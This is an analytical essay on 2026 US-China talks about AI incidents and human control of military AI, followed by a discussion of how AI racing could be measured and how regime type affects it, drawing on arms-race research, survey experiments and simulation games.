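American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

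Trump and Xi revived the idea during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. When they met again in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which agree closely except that the American one refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

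Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or how much each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported two months later, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), that public statements still didn't identify who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

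Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech on November 10, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange would be a modest form of the knowledge sharing that Stafford and Trager propose, though neither side would promise restraint.

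Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

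But the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Chinese state media, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that China's official summary named no limits on military systems. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on safety, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese summary identifies what those guardrails would be.

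Outsiders couldn't easily check the military promise even if the governments wrote it down. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A foreign inspector watching a missile launch can't tell whether an officer considered the target or just accepted the software's suggestion. Both leaders might keep the promise anyway, since neither wants a machine to start a war without him. They would be more tempted to break it during a war if waiting for human approval made their forces too slow.

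Neither country accepted a public limit on training, computing or the development of superintelligence. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Bessent insisted that American developers must keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

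The talks could still reduce some dangers. If one country's AI system accidentally attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But a channel for explaining such incidents gives neither side a reason to slow down or a way to check whether the other has.

It may also fail when the governments need it most. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modeled partly on military talks about safety at sea. China canceled a round of those talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Trump and Xi have another chance to put their AI understanding in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

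### Whether regime type makes promises more credible

Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can make more believable threats because voters punish a leader who makes a public commitment and then backs down. Weeks found in 2008 that most autocracies could make credible threats too, since insiders can punish their leaders, but that personalist regimes were at a disadvantage. In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser corrected the data on military threats and found no good evidence that threats by democracies work better.

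Research on cooperation is more relevant to a promise to limit AI than research on threats is. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 1999 that two democracies or two autocracies cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy, which is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. In 2009 she and two colleagues found that countries are more likely to break alliances when a new leader depends on different supporters than the previous leader did, though this effect was weaker in democracies.

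These findings probably apply only partly to AI. Voters can punish a broken promise only if they learn about it and wanted the president to keep it. Americans generally favor caution, but many might approve if a president resumed racing because he suspected China of cheating. Nobody in China could hold Xi to his word if he secretly told Chinese developers to resume racing.

An open society also makes some kinds of cheating harder. American developers face journalists, courts, whistleblowers and stock market rules, so China already learns a good deal about them. The United States learns less about Chinese developers, so it would want more intrusive inspections. A personalist ruler could be the least willing to accept such inspections, because they might reveal weaknesses that his domestic enemies could use.

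Democracies also struggle to make lasting promises. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and a president can abandon a predecessor's non-treaty agreement. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enriching uranium in exchange for relief from sanctions, and President Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018.

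## How racing could be measured and compared across regimes

Researchers who study war can compare many countries, under every main kind of regime, over many years. Some countries change regime during that time, so researchers can compare the same country under different regimes. They also have written rules for deciding which side started a dispute.

Because the records are public, anyone can repeat a test with different choices to see whether the result changes. *Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online textbook, combines Weeks's regime types with another list of disputes and an estimate of each leader's willingness to use force. In the raw figures for 1945 to 1999, strongmen and bosses started disputes most often, as Weeks expected. But in a statistical model, a leader's willingness to use force mattered most under bosses and machines. Weeks had found machines no more belligerent than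 democracies. The chapter acknowledges that its simpler method could explain the difference. Weeks compared pairs of states and controlled for more of their circumstances, so her result is probably more reliable.

Unlike wars, instances of AI racing have not been listed by country and year, and researchers have not even agreed on what would count as one. They also cannot observe how OpenAI would behave without rivals, which is the comparison that the definition of racing requires. They can still measure a developer's speed, its response to rivals and the safety work it gives up.

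### Speed

Speed is the easiest part of racing to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had records of 3,545 models by June 13, 2026. It also keeps databases of more than 500 chip clusters and of developers' computing power, revenue, funding and staff. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, and researchers can use this rule to choose cases consistently.

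These records depend on what developers make public, so a secret government project might not appear in them. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of improvements in methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

National totals of computing power can also mislead, because a country could add many chips without its frontier developers moving any faster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and several of them rent it to customers in other industries. It thinks frontier developers probably use less than half of the total.

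The time between releases is a closer measure of racing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used test scores to estimate how often eight leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made an advance. The typical gap ran from about 2.6 to 4.75 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic advanced fastest. But developers use models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical model of competing AI companies, therefore assumes that outsiders see a new capability only after a delay. A company could speed up its internal work while its releases stayed evenly spaced.

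Besides data on a developer's speed, a researcher needs an estimate of how fast it would have gone without competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates this kind of difference, the "racing wedge", by comparing competing labs with labs under a common rule. In its main example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the labs race and 4.1 percent if they coordinate. But the paper assumes that racing labs put half of their computing into research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that share. It therefore calculates the consequences of an assumed amount of racing without measuring how much racing occurs.

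### Response to rivals

If a developer speeds up whenever a rival advances, it is probably racing. A researcher could list the dates of rivals' advances and check whether the developer's next release came soon afterwards. But frontier developers release models so often that many apparent responses would be coincidences. A developer that releases a model every three months on average, at random times, has a 63 percent chance of releasing one in the three months after any given date. The researcher would have to show that releases came sooner after a rival's advance than chance would predict.

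OpenAI's behavior after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, shows how hard it can be to code a single case. Sam Altman wrote a week later that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and the company released o3-mini on January 31. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and had already planned to release it around the end of January, so the release date isn't clear evidence of a response to R1.

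Leaders also respond to their beliefs about a rival, which may be wrong. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, describes the "bomber gap" of the 1950s. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had only about 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. A researcher who compared the American fleet with actual M-4 production could easily miss that fear of a rival was driving the buildup.

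A good measure of response needs dated evidence of what decision-makers believed. Governments often keep intelligence estimates secret for decades. Company emails occasionally become public sooner, as some of OpenAI's did in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it.

### Safety given up

Lost safety work is closest to what people fear about racing, but it is poorly recorded. Safety frameworks are the easiest records to compare because developers publish dated versions. A researcher could mark each promise that a new version strengthens, weakens or drops, and note whether the text mentions competitors. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 would count as weaker because it dropped the pledge to pause. This method puts companies that make precise promises at a disadvantage, because a developer with no framework has no promises to weaken.

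Leading developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests they ran on it. The cards vary in detail and are sometimes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. Developers seldom include the exact dates of testing, so some of the best evidence of shortened tests has come from journalists. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its latest models, where it had previously given them several months. A shorter test isn't always worse, though, because software can now do some of the work that people used to do by hand.

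A release past a stated danger threshold is easier to date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after designating it Critical, but added safeguards before releasing it. Researchers would include Astra if they counted every release past a threshold, but might leave it out if they counted only releases without the promised safeguards.

Independent ratings combine many of these details. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers on their risk assessments, safety frameworks and other practices, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. A company can get a better grade by disclosing more, without becoming safer. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so other raters should check its judgments. A low grade may also reflect carelessness rather than competition.

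### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began to describe the causes of war in equations. His best-known model treats an arms race as a process of action and reaction between two countries. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations, in which x is country A's stock of arms and y is country B's:

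dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast that country's stock is growing. In the first, k is how strongly A reacts to B's arms, a is the burden of the arms A already has, and g is A's grievance, which pushes it to arm even if B has nothing. In the second, l, b and h are the corresponding quantities for B.

Suppose two rival countries each start with 100 units of AI computing power. Each year, each country adds 0.4 units for every unit its rival has, cuts 0.3 units for every unit of its own because of the cost, and adds another 10 units out of grievance. If we update the totals once a year, both countries follow the same path.

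| Year | Reaction to rival | Burden of own stock | Grievance | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | −30 | +10 | 120 |
| 2 | +48 | −36 | +10 | 142 |
| 3 | +56.8 | −42.6 | +10 | 166.2 |

Growth speeds up every year. If each country reacted half as strongly, adding 0.2 units for each unit its rival has, the three terms in the first year would be +20, −30 and +10. These sum to zero, so both countries would stay at 100. In general, the buildup grows without limit when k × l is larger than a × b.

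Suppose instead that the two countries ignore each other. Each uses rental income from its computers to enlarge its stock by 10 percent a year, and money from new investors to add another 10 units a year. Its stock goes from 100 to 120, 142 and 166.2, as in the race, so we can't tell from total growth alone whether the countries are racing.

Richardson took the rapid growth of military spending by Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model, in which each side arms in response to the other. Smith points out that domestic arms industries or a shared fear of a third country could have produced the same growth. In AI, rival countries also respond to the same customers and technical discoveries. When researchers show that larger models work better, developers everywhere have a reason to buy more chips.

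An event that affects only one side would help researchers tell the explanations apart. Suppose B unexpectedly gains 50 units for reasons unrelated to the market. In the race, A adds another 20 units the following year (0.4 × 50), while in the market example A's plans don't change. Such events are rare, and researchers would have to be sure that A knew about B's gain.

Richardson left the meaning of his terms open, so others can apply the model to almost anything. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a similar action and reaction between two nations and assumes that total computing power determines each one's power in AI. The burden term fits AI badly because battleships cost money to keep, whereas a data center can earn the money to build the next one, so a large stock of data centers may speed up growth.

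Smith reports that researchers have found limited evidence of stable Richardson equations even for military spending. India and Pakistan fit the equations better than most countries between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. Researchers should expect at least as much trouble finding stable equations for AI, because it changes faster than armies do.

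### How coding choices changed the findings on arms races

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth before each dispute and counted a high result as an arms race. He reported that disputes that followed an arms race nearly always became wars, while other disputes almost never did.

Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index and showed in 1983 how much Wallace's result depended on it. Multiplying two countries' growth rates can make a one-sided buildup look like a race. If one country's forces grow by 20 percent a year and the other's by 2 percent, the product is 40, higher than the 36 for two countries that both grow by 6 percent. Wallace had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each separately. Diehl required rapid growth on both sides and found no clear link between arms races and war.

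In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. In one test, she applied Diehl's measure to about three times as many disputes as he had used and found a moderate link between arms races and escalation.

| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
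|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Douglas Gibler and two colleagues changed the list of cases again in 2005. Earlier researchers had mostly started from disputes and looked back for arms races, so they missed arms races that never led to one. Gibler's team identified arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed, and found that these races made both disputes and wars more likely.

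The link between arms races and war still might not be causal. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to test whether it was direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that expect a quarrel to lead to war will both arm, and the quarrel, not the arms race, may then cause the war.

Researchers who code AI races could count one event several times, much as Wallace did with the world wars. For example, Google, Baidu and others hurried out chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a researcher could mistakenly treat each response as a separate race. Researchers who studied only famous releases would also miss the occasions when a rival advanced and nobody hurried to respond. They should therefore write their coding rules before they look at the results, and report how the results change under other reasonable rules.

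### Why two countries are not enough

Even with perfect measures of racing, there would be too few countries to compare. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China had 15 percent. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, shows that the two countries account for nearly all of the estimated computing used to train frontier models.

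Comparing the United States and China would not reveal how the kind of government affects racing, because the two countries also differ in wealth, population, access to advanced chips and their position in the race. Suppose researchers agreed on a racing score and gave the United States 80 and China 60. American democracy might account for the gap, or limited access to chips might have held China back. It could even be that China would have scored only 40 without a personalist ruler.

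More years of data would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not explain the gap. Twenty years of scores for two countries give 40 data points, but only one comparison between regimes if neither country changes its regime. A change would help only if little else happened at the same time. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, but in the following years it faced American chip controls and the arrival of ChatGPT, which could also have affected its scores.

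Adding Britain, France or the United Arab Emirates would help less than it seems. Most governments cannot afford a frontier program, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could afford one. Way and Weeks faced a milder version of this problem with nuclear weapons and limited some of their comparisons to relevant countries. Applying the same rule to frontier AI would leave very few countries to compare.

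### Comparisons of companies, policies and leaders

There are more AI companies than superpowers, so a researcher could compare how companies with different owners respond to the same rival's advance. This would test whether leaders who are harder to punish take more risks. Meta's shareholders can't remove Mark Zuckerberg, for example, whereas Microsoft's could vote out its directors. The comparison could also test whether companies running out of money cut more safety work. But there are only about eight frontier developers, and founders who keep control may differ from other executives in ways unrelated to their voting shares.

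Data on national policies are available for many more states. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, keeps a database of AI policies from dozens of countries, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes estimates of where AI chips go, based on customs and production data. These sources could show whether personalist rulers buy more AI for their police, or whether countries with many veto players are slower to regulate. They can't show who would race for superintelligence, because a country may publish an ambitious strategy and never pay for it, and a Gulf monarchy may buy chips mainly because it has oil money to invest.

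Comparing one country before and after a change of leader holds its size and geography constant and could reveal the effect of the leader's character. But other important events often coincide with the change. Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so either event could have caused any change in American policy that month.

In a 2005 article on economic growth, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken got around this problem by studying leaders who had died in office from illness or accidents, because such deaths rarely depend on the state of the economy. Growth changed after the deaths, mostly in autocracies, which suggests that a leader matters more when few people can restrain him. The same method could test how much leaders affect AI policy in smaller countries, but there may never be enough such deaths among the leaders of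 AI powers.

### Survey experiments and games

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give officials different versions of the same scenario. Half might read that voters would punish a president for falling behind China, and half that voters would punish him for an accident. If the two groups then gave different advice, voters' wishes would be the likely reason. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo used this approach with members of Israel's parliament and reported in 2020 that the members were more willing to use force when the public favored it.

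Officials are hard to recruit, and those who serve a personalist ruler may not dare to answer honestly. With 200 officials split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 14 percentage points, so such a survey could detect only a large effect.

In a game, people have to act under pressure rather than say what they would do. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all trying to develop very powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides where to direct its research, and it can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators noticed in 43 games. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it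 internally. States that were losing sometimes attacked to stop the winner from deploying its system.

Players acting as the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the American one. This is weak evidence about China, because most of the groups were in Britain or the United States and many players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the facilitators helped design the game, ran it and interpreted it. Only 17 of the games have a completed standard record.

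A stricter version could test gambling for resurrection. Organizers could remove the leaders of some randomly chosen teams if those teams fall behind, and see whether leaders who face this threat take more risks late in the game. They would need many more games, played by otherwise the same rules and judged by people who didn't know what the researchers expected.

AI models could supply the data. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. It suggests that models could play thousands of such games, but warns that researchers must first learn where the models do and don't reason like people. Models have probably also been trained on the research on dictators and war, so a model told to play a dictator might repeat that research's conclusions instead of testing them.

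Simple laboratory games give researchers more control but are less realistic. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyzed 2,888 choices by 338 volunteers. In its fullest model, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The data did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions, which concerned the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. They found the reaction to opponents afterwards, so it needs to be replicated. But the experiment shows that researchers can observe responses to a rival directly instead of inferring them from release dates.

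### A study that could count against transfer

A similar game could assign regime type by lottery, so the study would not be limited by the small number of countries. Each group would have three players, a leader and two insiders, racing against a computer that follows a fixed script. Every round, the leader would choose between safe development, which moves the group forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps but adds to the risk of an accident that costs all three players money. Leaders would earn a bonus for each round they remained leader.

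In half the groups, the two insiders could replace the leader if both agreed, and in the other half they could do nothing. The researchers would also vary the insiders' incentives. Some would earn most of their money from speed, like investors, and others from avoiding an accident.

| Design choice | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Unit | One group of three players |
| Outcome | Share of rounds in which the original leader chooses unsafe development while in the post |
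| Comparison | Removable against irremovable leaders, separately for each kind of insider |
| Size | 150 groups in each of the four conditions, or 1,800 players |

If groups' shares typically varied by about 30 percentage points around the average, a study of this size would have a little over an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. The computer's script would include a sudden advance at a randomly chosen round, so that researchers could also test whether leaders who could not be removed reacted to it more strongly.

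If the war findings transfer, removable leaders should choose unsafe development less often than irremovable ones, whatever the insiders want. The clearest evidence against transfer would be removable leaders choosing it at least as often, even when insiders mainly feared an accident. If removable leaders were safer with cautious insiders but less safe with insiders who profited from speed, the threat of removal would restrain leaders in the first case and push them to race in the second.

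This study would test only whether the threat of removal restrains a leader. Volunteers don't fight their way to power or fear a coup, and they risk a few dollars rather than a catastrophe. Researchers could make the test more realistic by repeating it with officials and company managers, although the sample would probably be smaller.
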